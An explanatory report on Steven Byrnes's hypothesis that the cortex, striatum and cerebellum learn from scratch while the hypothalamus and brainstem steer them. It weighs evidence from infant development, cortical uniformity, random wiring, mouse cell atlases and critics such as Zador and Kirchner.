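# "Learning from scratch": Steven Byrnes's claim about the cortex and its use in AI alignment

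## What the claim says and where it came from

"Learning from scratch" is the hypothesis that more than 90% of the human brain by volume, including the whole cortex, starts life producing nothing useful and becomes useful only by learning. The rest, mainly the hypothalamus and the brainstem, works from the outset because the genome builds it for particular jobs, including steering what the other parts learn. Steven Byrnes, a physicist who moved into AI safety research, proposed the hypothesis in this form. Byrnes states it most fully in *“Learning from scratch” in the brain* (2022, revised 2026), the second part of an online series on how people might safely build an artificial general intelligence that works on the brain's principles.

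This report refers to several brain regions throughout. The cortex is the layered outer part of the brain. In people, most of it is neocortex, which handles many functions, including vision, language and planning. Byrnes also counts the hippocampus, which is central to memory, and part of the amygdala, which has a large role in fear and other emotions. The striatum, beneath the cortex, helps to select actions and learn from reward. The cerebellum, at the back of the head, is best known for coordinating movement. The brainstem connects the brain to the spinal cord and maintains breathing and heartbeat. Its upper end, the midbrain, also processes sights and sounds. The hypothalamus, a small region at the base of the brain, regulates hunger, thirst, body temperature and hormones.

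### The definition

Byrnes defines a part of the brain as learning from scratch if it begins by "outputting fitness-improving signals no more often than chance" and improves on that only through learning within the individual's lifetime. Because the definition concerns outputs, a region could have an intricate structure before any learning and still meet it, as long as its initial signals help the animal no more than random ones would.

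Byrnes often writes that the cortex is "useless at birth", and admits that this is a simplification. Learning can begin in the womb, where a fetus can learn from sounds, its own movements and the state of its body. It may also learn from retinal waves, spontaneous activity that sweeps across the retina before the eyes open. Refuting the hypothesis would therefore require showing that the cortex is useful before it has learned anything, which is much harder to check than whether it is useful at birth.

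Byrnes offers two comparisons for different readers. The first, for people who work in machine learning, is with a deep neural network, a large set of simple units joined by connections of adjustable strength, called weights. Programmers normally set the weights to random values, so the network's first outputs are noise, and training then adjusts the weights until the outputs become useful. The network's layout may be simple or very complicated. It will also have an inductive bias, a built-in tendency to learn some patterns more easily than others. For example, convolutional networks, which engineers use for images, learn patterns among neighbouring pixels more easily and treat a pattern the same way wherever it appears in the image. But the network still has to learn every pattern it uses. Byrnes proposes that the cortex starts from random weights "or something equivalent", which some neuroscientists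 dispute.

For neuroscientists, Byrnes compares learning from scratch to memory. The ability to recall things is very useful to an animal, but only once it has memories. He thinks of the cortex, striatum and cerebellum as special kinds of memory modules. The neocortex, for instance, can store a vast web of interconnected patterns and query its own contents, but it starts out as empty as any other memory. His simplest example is a new flash drive, which has nothing to read until someone writes to it. The category is therefore broad enough to include things with no intelligence at all.

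### What it leaves innate

None of this means that the genome puts no information into the cortex. Byrnes lists four kinds of innate ingredient:

- Learning rules, which determine how neurons and their connections durably change in a given situation.
- Inference rules, which determine what signals the cortex sends out right now, given what it has already learned.
- Large-scale wiring: which areas connect to which others, and to the cortex's inputs and outputs.
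- Settings such as the speed of learning. These can differ from place to place, change as the animal grows up (hence "sensitive periods" in childhood) and shift from moment to moment under the influence of chemicals such as acetylcholine.

An earlier post, Byrnes's *My computational framework for the brain* (2020), gives an example of innate wiring. Strong connections run from the start between the areas that move the toes and the areas that receive information about where the toes are. Without these connections, an animal could in principle still discover the relationship by routing the information around the cortex less directly, but it would learn more slowly and less well. The wiring brings the two streams of information together, and the animal still has to learn how they are related.

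Byrnes sets no limit on how complicated the innate ingredients may be. Fifty thousand different learning algorithms in 50,000 parts of the cortex would still count as learning from scratch, although he thinks the real cortex runs something much closer to a single algorithm. He does rule out a circuit in the cortex that already does a useful job, such as picking out faces, before experience of any kind has shaped it. He rejects the label "blank slate" because it suggests a cortex with no innate design.

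Byrnes also wants to keep the hypothesis separate from the nature-nurture debate, partly because it covers only part of the brain and leaves room for many instincts in the rest. In addition, learning from scratch need not mean learning from the environment. He imagines a bird whose brainstem has an innate ability to judge a good song but no instructions for singing one. A learning algorithm that starts from nothing could learn to sing by trial and error, using the innate ability to score each attempt. Every bird of the species would end up with the proper song, and biologists would rightly call the song innate, even though each bird had to learn it.

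Byrnes presents this as a made-up example, and real songbirds are more complicated. *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience*, in the magazine Asterisk, recounts that dopamine neurons in the songbird brain fire according to how well a note came out. The young bird also practises thousands of times, but it judges each note against its memory of an older bird's song. The instinct seems to be to copy a tutor, so part of the system that judges the song is learned too. The example still shows that a behaviour can be typical of a whole species and yet come from a learning algorithm that began with nothing useful in it.

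The hypothesis also differs from the observation that the brain is plastic. Plasticity means only that something in the brain durably changes under certain conditions. Byrnes compares it to a variable in a computer program. Every learning algorithm has variables, but so do programs that don't learn, such as a video game that tracks a player's health. His main example is a circuit in the mouse hypothalamus, which Stagkourakis and colleagues described in 2020. A connection there grows stronger each time the mouse wins a fight, and the stronger connection makes the mouse more aggressive. The circuit in effect counts wins, and the genome has fixed in advance both what it counts and how the count affects behavior.

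To tell the two apart, Byrnes looks at how many quantities change with experience and asks whether a bigger version of the system would work better after training. A learning algorithm may have thousands or millions of adjustable quantities and would probably work better with more. The fight counter may have only one, and it is hard to say what enlarging it would mean. Byrnes groups the fight counter with a midbrain mechanism that keeps an animal's maps of sight, sound and eye movement aligned and can correct itself when the animal wears prism glasses. He guesses that this mechanism might need around eight adjustable numbers, but says he does not know the details. He accepts that the boundary is blurred in principle, but reports that every example he has looked into falls clearly on one side. He needs the distinction to claim that the hypothalamus and brainstem do not learn from scratch,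 because both are plainly plastic.

### The two-part map

Byrnes calls the parts that learn from scratch the Learning Subsystem. It comprises the whole cortex, the cerebellum and what he calls the extended striatum, which takes in the nucleus accumbens, the lateral septum and the part of the amygdala that does not belong to the cortex. The cortex and striatum together make up about 80% of the volume of the human brain and the cerebellum about 10%. (Those round figures add up to 90% rather than to more than 90%, though nothing in his argument hangs on the difference.)

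Byrnes calls the parts of the brain that do not learn from scratch the Steering Subsystem. It consists of the hypothalamus, the brainstem and a few smaller structures, including parts of the pallidum, which lies next to the striatum and receives much of its output. The thalamus does not fit neatly into either subsystem. It passes signals to and from the cortex and takes part in the cortex's learning, but it also has other functions. Byrnes expects some minor exceptions elsewhere, perhaps a small cluster of cells within the cortex or striatum that controls an innate behaviour, and claims only that the division is broadly right.

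A learning system with no guidance could become very good at predicting what it sees and hears without ever doing anything to keep the animal alive. The Steering Subsystem, named for its job of providing that guidance, sends out training signals, the most important of which is reward. According to Asterisk, rewards for survival or reproduction as such would be of little use because they would arrive far too late to shape a young animal's behaviour. Evolution instead built in rewards for more immediate things like food, warmth, play and company, and these rewards differ between species. On this account, people learn to deceive one another and squirrels learn to bury nuts because different rewards trained them, even though the learning parts of their brains have much the same structure.

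Training signals need not be rewards. In *My computational framework for the brain*, Byrnes suggests that a midbrain circuit responds to anything roughly face-like and turns a baby's eyes towards it. The cortex then receives far more views of faces than it otherwise would, so it learns about faces early and well, even though it starts without a face detector of its own.

The Steering Subsystem also produces some behaviour by itself. Mice have a brainstem circuit that detects an approaching bird, and it connects directly to another brainstem circuit that makes the mouse run. This reflex shows why Byrnes thinks each subsystem needs its own senses. To build it, the genome has to connect a particular detector to a particular response. On his hypothesis, the visual cortex contains no such detector until the mouse has had some visual experience, and a mouse that had to learn to recognise hawks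 might be killed before it did. Even after the cortex has learned what a swooping bird looks like, the genome could not have specified in advance which cells would represent it. So the detector has to be in a part of the brain whose wiring is the same in every mouse.

In mammals that part is the superior colliculus, a visual centre in the midbrain that responds quickly to motion, threats and faces. Byrnes describes the same doubling for touch, smell, pain and the sense of where one's limbs are. The mouse circuit is good evidence that a brainstem can carry out a complete and rather sophisticated behaviour without the cortex. It does not settle the disputed question of whether the mouse's visual cortex is also ready for use before experience.

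The idea of a clever outer brain over an instinctive inner one will remind many readers of the "triune brain", the neuroscientist Paul MacLean's theory of a reptilian core, a mammalian limbic system and a primate neocortex. *Introduction to Neuroscience*, a Stanford course page, lists that theory as discredited. Byrnes agrees that it is mostly wrong, and keeps only its emphasis on the difference between the cortex and what lies below. He divides brain structures by whether they learn from scratch, regardless of their evolutionary age. MacLean therefore put the basal ganglia in the reptilian core, whereas Byrnes groups the striatum, their largest part, with the cortex. Byrnes also doesn't treat the learning part as a late addition. He regards the pallium in lizards and birds as equivalent to the neocortex, and thinks the earliest vertebrates had simple versions of both subsystems.

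### From "blank slate" to "more than 90%"

Others had proposed much of this before him. Jeff Hawkins popularised the idea that one learning algorithm runs throughout the cortex in his 2004 book *On Intelligence*. In *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine* (2015), Jacob Cannell argued that the only innate parts of the mind are the machinery of learning and reward, a rough initial architecture and a small library of simple circuits. Byrnes gives innate circuits a much bigger role than Cannell did. He expects the circuits of the hypothalamus and brainstem to need a longer specification than the cortex's learning algorithm, because they do so many unrelated things.

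Byrnes first described his version of the claim using "blank slate", a term he now avoids. In October 2019 he used it in the title of a post, *Human Instincts, Symbol Grounding, and the Blank-Slate Neocortex*. *Gary Marcus vs Cortical Uniformity* (Byrnes, 2020) refers back to that post and to Cannell's essay. *My computational framework for the brain*, from September 2020, still had a section headed "Blank-slate neocortex". At that stage he placed the amygdala among the instinctive parts of the brain, and he moved it to the parts that learn from scratch only after further reading.

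Byrnes adopted the present name in *Big picture of phasic dopamine* (2021), a long post about the brain's reward signals. He dropped "blank slate" as confusing and "clickbaity" and wrote of "learning-from-scratch-ism" instead. He also extended the claim, which he had previously applied mainly to the neocortex and hippocampus, to the whole telencephalon. This large division of the brain contains the cortex, striatum and pallidum, and makes up 87% of brain volume in humans but only 22% in frogs. Adding the cerebellum brought the human figure to 96%. He wrote that he had not looked much into the evidence for or against this broader claim, and was adopting it as a working assumption because it made sense of things that had puzzled him, especially the amygdala.

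By February 2022, when the series post first appeared, Byrnes had turned the working assumption into a stated hypothesis, supported by a section of evidence. It still covered the whole telencephalon. He narrowed it in July 2024 because he had come to see parts of the pallidum as an extension of the brainstem's arousal system, which put them on the steering side. He also removed the thalamus to avoid claiming too much. These two changes lowered the figure from 96% to "more than 90%". The hypothesis still included the cortex, striatum and cerebellum.

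In the revision of January 2026, Byrnes kept the map unchanged but rewrote the passage on plasticity and restated how confident he was. He also expanded his survey of who agrees with him, having learned more about the range of opinion, as he explains in his announcement, *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”* (2026). He considers *Beyond Evolutionary Psychology* (2017) the book closest to his own view. In it, Ellis and Solms likewise separate hard-wired from "soft-wired" parts of the brain and deny that the neocortex has any innate cognitive modules. In a preprint of May 2026, *Neuroscience of human social instincts*, Byrnes still describes the algorithms of the Learning Subsystem as "randomly-initialized".

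## The case that the cortex learns from scratch

In *“Learning from scratch” in the brain*, Byrnes gives four reasons for his hypothesis that the cortex learns from scratch. The hypothesis has helped him explain a great deal about the mind, the cortex seems to do very little for newborns, all parts of the cortex look broadly alike, and some of its wiring looks random. Together, these reasons leave him "quite confident". Some of them are much easier for other people to check than the rest.

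### Explanatory success

Byrnes finds the first reason the most convincing. He reports that people who doubt the hypothesis seldom object because of particular data. More often, they have never considered it or can't see how a brain built that way would work. So he keeps asking how a cortex that learns from scratch could produce specific abilities. If nobody could imagine an answer for some ability, that would suggest the hypothesis is wrong. Good answers for many different abilities would support it but not prove it.

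This test has some force because the hypothesis rules out many explanations. Someone who believes in innate cortical modules can explain a new ability by proposing another module, but Byrnes has to say how the cortex learned the ability, what signal indicated when it was right, and where that signal came from. To explain face recognition, he relies on the midbrain circuit that turns a baby's eyes towards faces. He reasons that he would soon have got stuck if his assumptions were wrong, but says he keeps finding explanations that feel "delightfully elegant and satisfying".

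But Byrnes is judging his own explanations. He usually knew the facts before he explained them, and an elegant explanation can be false. A theory that allowed a few innate circuits in the cortex might explain the same facts just as well. His record is a good reason for him to keep working with the hypothesis, but a much weaker reason for other people to believe it, unless the explanations lead to predictions that could fail.

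### Newborn behaviour

If Byrnes is right, any useful behaviour an animal has not learned must come from the Steering Subsystem. Morton and Johnson (1991), in *CONSPEC and CONLERN*, proposed a similar division between innate and learned responses to faces. On their theory, infants are born with some information about how a face is arranged, which draws their gaze to facelike patterns. A separate mechanism learns what faces look like, but does not influence where a baby looks until about two months of age. Byrnes quotes their view that newborn activity is "mainly controlled by subcortical mechanisms", meaning regions below the cortex.

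In *Protracted development of motor cortex constrains rich interpretations of infant cognition*, Blumberg and Adolph (2023) make the much broader claim that the cortex does not control movements of the eyes, face, head or limbs at birth. In people, they argue, it begins to do so only at around three to six months.

Their best evidence comes from animals. A small electric current in the motor cortex of an adult rat makes the rat move. In pups, the current has no such effect until about 25 days after birth, when it produces only simple movements, such as extending the wrist. Grasping follows at about 30 days. Yet nerve fibres from the motor cortex reach the cells that drive the muscles within days of birth, so a physical connection doesn't prove that the cortex controls movement. In kittens younger than 60 days, the current causes movement at only 5% of the sites tested, compared with about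 67% a month later. The young motor cortex instead senses movement. Its cells fire after a limb moves, while cells in the red nucleus, a part of the midbrain, fire beforehand.

In *Motor cortex activity during sleep and wake movements sharpens across development*, Reid, Sattler and Dooley (2026) directly compared the red nucleus, in the midbrain, with the motor cortex in seven 24-day-old rats without anaesthetic. When a sleeping rat twitched, 45% of the related firing in the red nucleus came before the twitch, compared with 29% in the motor cortex. For waking movements, the figures were 14% and 7%. The red nucleus still had the larger share of firing before movement, although the motor cortex fired before twitches more often than it does at 12 days.

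The human evidence is less direct. A stroke in an adult's cortex often causes immediate paralysis, whereas a similar stroke around birth has no visible effect on movement until the baby is at least six months old. Blumberg and Adolph first wrote that newborns move when researchers stimulate their motor cortex with magnetic pulses from outside the head. In a later article, they wrote that the pulses activate the arm muscles without producing movement.

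That later article answered two sets of critics. In *Multiple pathways to developmental continuity in infant cognition*, Aslin, Fox and colleagues object that nobody has direct evidence of a disconnection between the infant cortex and eye movements. They ask why, if there is one, measures of what young infants look at agree so well with electrical recordings from the cortex. In *No evidence for discontinuity between infants and adults*, Liu, Raz and colleagues (2023) suggest that the cortex has a weak influence from the start, which gradually strengthens. They admit that this idea goes well beyond existing data.

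Blumberg and Adolph (2023), in *Infant action and cognition*, reply that brain activity can accompany a behaviour without causing it. They add that motor cortex in macaques also begins to produce movement late. But they concede that they found no study, in any species, that used stimulation to test when the cortex begins to control the eyes. This is a serious gap, because much of what psychologists believe about young infants comes from measuring where and for how long they look.

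A study of adult monkeys raises a further difficulty about faces. Yu, Katz and colleagues (2023), in *Short-latency preference for faces in the primate superior colliculus*, found midbrain cells that respond more strongly to faces than to other objects within 50 milliseconds, sooner than the face areas of the cortex do. These cells look like the midbrain face detector that Byrnes needs, but they almost stopped responding to pictures of any kind when the researchers temporarily silenced the relay that carries signals from the eye to the visual cortex. The midbrain's preference for faces therefore probably depends on signals that have already passed through the visual cortex. If the same is true of newborns, the cortex contributes to their preference for faces, one of the best-known innate behaviours. The study tested only adults, so the newborn circuit could be different.

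The late start of the motor cortex helps Byrnes's case mainly by removing possible counterexamples. If the cortex can't yet move a newborn's limbs, the newborn's skilled limb movements aren't evidence of innate skill in the cortex. The late start doesn't show that the cortex learns from scratch, because an innate circuit can begin working late, just as the innate changes of puberty begin years after birth.

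Byrnes suggests asking three questions about any behaviour that seems to reveal innate knowledge in the cortex: whether the finding is real, whether the infant could already have learned the behaviour, and which part of the brain produces it. On the second question, he points out that a three-month-old has had about four million waking seconds to learn, in addition to its time in the womb.

Blumberg and Adolph discuss one experiment that raises all three questions. Researchers placed newborns face down on a small skateboard and found that babies of French mothers moved their limbs more when they heard French than when they heard English. The researchers concluded that newborns have cortical networks ready to recognise their native language, but they could not repeat the result with babies of English-speaking mothers. If the effect is real, the babies may well have learned the sound of French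 before birth. The brainstem also responds differently to different speech sounds, so the cortex need not be involved.

The most famous disputed case is imitation. Many books report that newborns stick out their tongues when an adult does so, but they may do this in response to anything interesting, including flashing lights and bursts of music. A meta-analysis, *Does Neonatal Imitation Exist?*, combined 336 results from 33 groups of newborns and found a fairly large average effect (0.68 standard deviations, 95% confidence interval 0.39 to 0.96). Results varied widely between studies, and none of 13 differences in method explained why. The meta-analysis leaves open the possibility that newborns do not imitate at all, and that researchers' freedom to choose how they analyse their data produced the positive average.

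Even if newborns do imitate, Blumberg and Adolph think the cortex cannot be responsible, because the long connections from visual to motor areas are not yet in place. It is hard to test the hypothesis with newborn evidence, because a defender can answer almost any finding by doubting the experiment, supposing that the baby had already learned, or attributing the behavior to the brainstem. Each answer may be correct in a given case, but it needs its own evidence.

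### Cortical uniformity

The third argument starts from cortical uniformity, the hypothesis that every part of the cortex runs roughly the same algorithm. Byrnes means that a scientist who thoroughly understood one area of the neocortex would be well on the way to understanding the whole cortex. The hypothesis allows areas to differ in their number of cell layers (three to six in most areas), the thickness of those layers, the shapes of their cells and their connections to the rest of the brain.

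One of Byrnes's reasons is that a range of intermediate forms connects three-layered and six-layered cortex. Unrelated algorithms could not be connected this way, because no series of small changes turns a program that sorts lists into one that solves logic puzzles while leaving a useful program at every step. A learning algorithm can keep working while someone gradually changes its settings or shrinks some of its layers.

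The adult cortex handles vision, hearing, movement, language and planning. If every area runs the same algorithm, learning can explain why the areas differ, because the same algorithm will end up doing different jobs if it receives different inputs and training signals. Engineers have shown this with the transformer, the network design behind modern chatbots, by training it to produce text, images and music and to control robots. Byrnes cannot see how a uniform cortex could do so many things without learning them. He also believes the cerebellum is uniform, though he reports no consensus on this, and more tentatively suggests the same of the striatum.

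The argument depends on the cortex being uniform, and neuroscientists disagree about whether it is. A commenter on Byrnes's post pointed out that cortical areas also differ in how they develop. Byrnes accepts that areas differ, but treats the differences as variations in settings and large-scale wiring.

Even if he is right about that, it does not quite follow that the cortex learns from scratch. Two trained transformers, one trained on text and the other on images, may run the same algorithm and differ only in their weights. Evolution could likewise, in principle, have given every cortical area the same algorithm but different useful starting weights. To rule this out, Byrnes needs a reason why the genome couldn't supply those weights, and his fourth argument offers one.

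### Random wiring

Pattern separation means mixing input signals into a much larger set of combinations, so that similar inputs become easier to tell apart. Byrnes explains it with a restaurant chain that wants to predict sales at possible new sites:

1. The chain collects information about each site, such as local unemployment, grocery prices and the ratings of nearby restaurants.
2. It mixes these inputs at random in a huge number of ways and applies a simple nonlinear rule. It might, for example, pass on a mixture only when the total is above some threshold. The recipes for the mixtures never change.
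3. With enough mixtures, a few will turn out to be informative by luck. One might be high only where unemployment is low and the local restaurants are bad.
4. A final layer learns from the sales of existing restaurants how much weight to give each mixture.

For inputs *x*, the mixtures are *h* = *f*(*Wx*) and the prediction is *v*·*h*. The random weights *W* stay fixed, and learning changes only *v*.

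An engineer would normally let both layers learn. Byrnes thinks this is difficult for a brain, because the error at the output would have to travel back through the second layer to correct the first. A fixed random layer gives some of the same benefit and leaves only one layer to train. Neuroscientists think small, numerous neurons called granule cells do the mixing in the cerebellum, the hippocampus and many areas of the neocortex.

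The argument for learning from scratch depends on *W* being random. If *W* differs from one animal to the next, a *v* that worked in the parent will be useless in the offspring, because the same cell now carries a different mixture. The genome therefore cannot supply a good *v* in advance. Byrnes can also use this to answer the objection that evolution would have given the cortex a head start if it could. Evolution can't do so where the inputs are random, however helpful a head start would be.

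Byrnes claims that the wiring is random only on a small scale. Innate large-scale wiring determines which inputs reach a neighbourhood, and chance determines how those inputs connect to the few dozen granule cells there. One of his reasons is the mathematical point that random mixing makes different patterns likely to activate largely different cells.

The experimental evidence comes from fruit flies. In a part of the fly brain called the mushroom body, Kenyon cells seem to do the same job as granule cells. Byrnes reports that the connections to these cells differ between genetically identical flies. Genes alone cannot explain those differences, so they must come from chance or perhaps from each fly's experience. The mixing is not completely random, since some combinations of inputs are more likely than others. Byrnes is unsure whether the same finding holds for vertebrates.

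For the human brain he relies on the size of the genome. An adult's cerebellum has about 50 billion granule cells, more than half of all the neurons in the brain. Each has about four inputs. Suppose that each input could come from any of ten nearby fibres. To record one choice out of ten takes log₂10, or about 3.32 bits, so a complete list of the connections would take up

50 billion × 4 × 3.32 bits ≈ 664 billion bits ≈ 83 gigabytes.

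The human genome has about three billion letters of two bits each, or roughly 0.75 gigabytes, and it has to encode the rest of the body too. Ten candidates is only an assumption, but the list would need 25 gigabytes even with two.

So the genome cannot contain a separate instruction for each connection, but the storage argument does not rule out a short rule that generates useful wiring. A rule such as "take one input from each of these four sources" needs hardly any storage, yet it would give all 50 billion cells an orderly set of inputs. Neuroscientists who favour innate structure in the cortex emphasise such compressed rules, under the name of the "genomic bottleneck".

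The case for randomness is also weaker in the cortex than in the cerebellum. Some cortical areas have no layer of granule cells. The same commenter objected that, in areas with such a layer, neighbouring cells carry similar signals because sensory areas form orderly maps. A cell in the next layer would then receive much the same information whichever neighbours it connected to, and circuits could evolve that use this consistency.

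### Cell types in the mouse brain

A newer kind of evidence comes from atlases of the whole mouse brain, which several teams published in 2023. The atlases sort neurons into types by their active genes. *Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain* (Chen and Macosko, 2026) compares the number of neurons in each region with the number of types. The cortex and cerebellum have the most neurons, but the brainstem, hypothalamus, thalamus and pallidum have the greatest variety of types.

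Chen and Macosko describe the relationship as a power law, in which the number of types is proportional to the number of neurons raised to some exponent. In the Learning Subsystem the exponent is below 1, so types increase more slowly than neurons. With an exponent of 0.5, for instance, a region with 100 times as many neurons would have ten times as many types. In the Steering Subsystem the exponent is above 1, so a region with ten times as many neurons would have more than ten times as many types.

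They attribute this to the subsystems' different functions. A learning algorithm can improve with more copies of the same parts, much as engineers enlarge a neural network without rewriting its code. Innate behaviours have little in common, so each needs its own circuit. Swallowing alone requires the brainstem to activate dozens of muscles in the right order and coordinate them with breathing.

This fits Byrnes's hypothesis well, but Chen and Macosko did not arrive at his division independently. They thank him for inspiring the idea of two subsystems and for helping during the writing. The counts do not depend on him, and his original 2022 map predates the atlases. However, that map placed the thalamus and pallidum with the learning regions, and they are among the most varied regions, so the data match his revised map better.

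Cell types also don't show whether connections start out random, because cells of a single type can connect either at random or very precisely. The retina, for example, is made of many copies of a few dozen cell types, and they form precise circuits that detect particular features of an image. A cortex with repeated parts could have precise innate circuits too.

### Support among neuroscientists

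Byrnes finds it hard to tell how many neuroscientists agree with him, because few have asked which parts of the brain learn from scratch. When he asked a veteran of the field for an up-to-date reference on the question, the veteran suggested a 25-year-old book. Besides Ellis and Solms, he expects Jeff Hawkins, the AI researcher Dileep George and many people who build computer models of the cortex to be sympathetic, though this is mostly guesswork.

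Randall O'Reilly, a computational neuroscientist at the University of California, Davis, is a clearer supporter. According to Byrnes, O'Reilly endorsed a cortex that learns from scratch in an interview and cited Morton and Johnson as evidence. *This is how the Neocortex Learns* (O'Reilly, 2026) describes the learning rule he believes the neocortex uses. Under this rule, the neocortex predicts what will happen next, the outcome arrives a fraction of a second later, and connections change according to whether activity rose or fell between prediction and outcome. He cites an experiment in which Jang and colleagues stimulated pairs of connected neurons for a tenth of a second, then for another tenth at the same rate or a different one. Connections strengthened when the rate rose from 25 to 50 pulses per second, weakened when it fell from 50 to 25, and showed no lasting change when it stayed the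 same.

O'Reilly broadly supports Byrnes, holding that a powerful, general-purpose algorithm operates throughout the neocortex and that human cognitive functions emerge there over years of learning. But his paper is about how connections change, and the learning rule it describes could refine an innate circuit as easily as build one from nothing. The paper also conflicts with part of the fourth argument. Byrnes suggests that random mixing evolved because neurons cannot easily send errors back through several layers, whereas O'Reilly argues that the neocortex does something very close to that. If O'Reilly is right, the neocortex needs a random layer less, though the cerebellum might still use one.

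## The case for innate structure in the cortex

Many researchers accept that the cortex learns but think that evolution gives it useful initial structure, which experience then revises. In *“Learning from scratch” in the brain*, Byrnes names several groups of opponents. Some argue from human behaviour, others from how quickly young animals become competent, and others from recordings of the cortex.

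### Innate modules and "evolutionary pretraining"

The best-known opponents believe in innate cognitive modules, mental systems shaped by natural selection for particular problems. Byrnes lists the psychologists Steven Pinker, Leda Cosmides and John Tooby, along with Joshua Tenenbaum and others who model thought as a kind of probabilistic computer program. Cosmides and Tooby argue that a general-purpose learner would have too little evidence to choose among too many possible conclusions, so people must have specialised machinery for tasks such as detecting cheats. The developmental psychologist Elizabeth Spelke's related theory of "core knowledge" proposes that infants start with a few separate systems for representing things such as objects, agents, number and space, and that later learning builds on them.

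Most of the evidence for these theories comes from behaviour, such as habits shared across cultures and expectations that appear very early in infants. This evidence can show that something is innate, but not which part of the brain contains it. Byrnes is enthusiastic about evolutionary psychology as a subject but thinks its practitioners use a mistaken framework. He puts the innate part in the hypothalamus and brainstem. In his view, the cortex then learns much the same things in everyone, just as two networks that start with different random weights can end up alike if they share a design, a learning rule and similar data.

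Byrnes used this reply when a commenter cited the "bouba/kiki" effect as a sign of built-in sensory processing. People in many cultures match the made-up word "bouba" to a rounded shape and "kiki" to a spiky one, and one small study found the effect in four-month-olds. Byrnes answered that infants everywhere have the same kind of body and brainstem and are subject to the same laws of physics. He speculated that sharp objects and "sharp" noises may both be unpleasant for innate reasons, and that the cortex learns to associate them. Without a test, this explanation is no better supported than an innate module.

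Other opponents speak of "evolutionary pretraining". Machine learning developers often train a network on a large body of general data and later adapt it to a narrower task. The second stage needs much less data because the network can already do useful things. In this analogy, evolution is the first stage and childhood is the second.

Byrnes thinks evolution is less like pretraining than like an engineer who tries out network designs, learning settings and reward functions. A convolutional network and a fully connected one will learn very different things from the same images, but people don't call choosing between them pretraining. Some of this dispute is only about words. One commenter who had called the cortex "heavily pre trained" meant that evolution had chosen its layout, and agreed that evolution does not supply working connection strengths. The substantive disagreement is with people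 who think evolution does supply them.

### The genomic bottleneck

In *A critique of pure learning* (2019), Anthony Zador, a neuroscientist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, begins with how quickly animals become competent. A colt can walk within hours of birth, a squirrel can jump from tree to tree within months, and spiders are born ready to hunt. By contrast, one artificial system for answering questions about images needed more than ten million labelled examples. A child who asked one question every second would need almost four months without sleep to hear as many answers. Animals can also learn from unlabelled experience, but Zador doubts that even a very clever algorithm could learn from it fast enough.

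Zador adds an evolutionary argument. Suppose one species performs at 98% of its adult level at birth, while a rival starts at 50% and needs a month to catch up. If they are otherwise equal, the first species will outcompete the second, because more of its young survive and it can breed sooner. He acknowledges that learning is an advantage when the environment changes quickly or when learners eventually perform better. The argument suggests why evolution would favor innate abilities where they are possible, but doesn't show how much innate structure the cortex can have.

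Byrnes's main complaint is that Zador treats the brain as a single thing and never considers that the cortex might differ greatly from the brainstem. Many of Zador's examples leave out the cortex. Spiders don't have one, and Byrnes can attribute a colt's first steps to circuits below it. Zador also describes deer mice that build burrows typical of their own species even when foster mothers of another species raise them. This is good evidence that the behaviour is innate, but it doesn't show which circuit produces it.

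Two of Zador's examples do involve the cortex. Place cells, in the hippocampus, fire when an animal is in a particular spot, and they form a map the first time a rat pup explores outside the nest. Monkeys raised without seeing faces prefer faces when they first encounter them, and people who lose a particular cortical area permanently lose some of their ability to process faces. Zador calls the innate part a scaffold, on which the animal learns particular places and faces. Byrnes can accept a scaffold for place cells if it is an innate tendency to learn maps. To explain the monkeys' preference, he needs the midbrain face detector described earlier, which may not work independently of the visual cortex.

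The genome is too small to hold a full list of neural connections, a limit Zador calls the "genomic bottleneck". For the human cortex, such a list might need at least 10¹⁵ bits, more than 100,000 times what the genome can hold. In *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* (2024), Shuvaev, Lachi, Zador and colleagues tested whether short rules could produce a network that works before it has learned anything.

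The researchers used two artificial networks. The large one performs a task, such as recognising handwritten digits. The small one stands in for the genome. It receives the labels of two neurons in the large network and outputs the strength of the connection between them. The researchers gave the large network random weights and trained it briefly, then trained the small network to reproduce the resulting weights. The large network started the next round of training from this imperfect copy. They repeated the cycle 500 times for the digit task.

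In their notation, the aim is to find a genome *G* that minimises

*J* = *E*₀(*G*) + *γH*(*G*).

*E*₀ is the large network's error before any training of its own, *H* is the size of the genome, and *γ* sets the penalty for genome size. In practice, the researchers chose a genome size and then reduced the error as far as they could.

| Task | Compression | Correct at the start | Correct after ordinary training |
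|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 322-fold | 94% | 98% |
| Handwritten digits | 1,038-fold | 79% | 98% |
| Colour photographs in ten categories | 92-fold | 76% | 89% |

A network with random weights gets about 10% right on either task. When the researchers shuffled the generated weights for the digit task, the initial score fell to chance, so the small network had captured more than the general range of the weights. In one video game, initial performance remained excellent at about 3,500-fold compression.

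These results weaken any argument that the genome is too small to specify useful starting weights, because they show that a short code can do so, but they don't show that the cortex uses such a code. Shuvaev and colleagues acknowledge that their procedure is biologically unrealistic, because it passes learned weights from one generation to the next. It also assumes that every neuron has a label that the wiring rule can use. Byrnes would expect this assumption to fail where local wiring is random, and the mouse atlases found relatively few cell types for the number of neurons in the cortex. The neurons in a developing cortex may not be distinct enough for such a rule to work.

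The innate starting weights also had limited benefits. On the photographs, the network began with a higher score but then improved no faster than an ordinary network that had reached the same score. Starting weights suited to digits slightly slowed learning on a new task, recognising clothes. The researchers got better results when they took a network for photographs and reused only its early layers, which detect simple features, to recognise house numbers. With a compressed first layer, the network reached 50% correct in about 3.2 rounds of training, compared with 4.8 when they copied the layer directly. Reusing the last two layers made learning slower than starting with random weights. If evolution gave the cortex some useful weights, the early visual areas would be a sensible place to look for them.

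### The exchange with Jan Kirchner

The strongest objections based on recordings of those areas came from Jan, the commenter who had disputed cortical uniformity and random wiring. His profile describes him as a PhD student in computational neuroscience at the Max Planck Institute for Brain Research in Frankfurt and links to a newsletter, *On Brains, Minds, And Their Possible Uses*, which gives his full name as Jan Hendrik Kirchner.

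In his first comment, in 2022, Kirchner asked why evolution wouldn't give parts of the cortex a head start if it could. The visual world has contained edges for as long as there have been eyes, so it would make sense for the cortex to begin with some idea of an edge. He also doubted that "randomly initialized" means anything in a brain. An engineer sets an artificial network's weights before training starts, but in a brain, neurons migrate, form connections and lose them while signals are already passing through. He asked whether initialisation was supposed to happen when the first synapses form, at birth, or later.

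Byrnes answered the first point with his argument from random wiring. For the second, he asked whether a computer program that did the same useful things as the neocortex, for the same reasons, might look like a learning-from-scratch algorithm. Kirchner agreed that it might, and that whatever evolution had put in the cortex was probably not strictly necessary. But he still doubted that the actual brain works that way.

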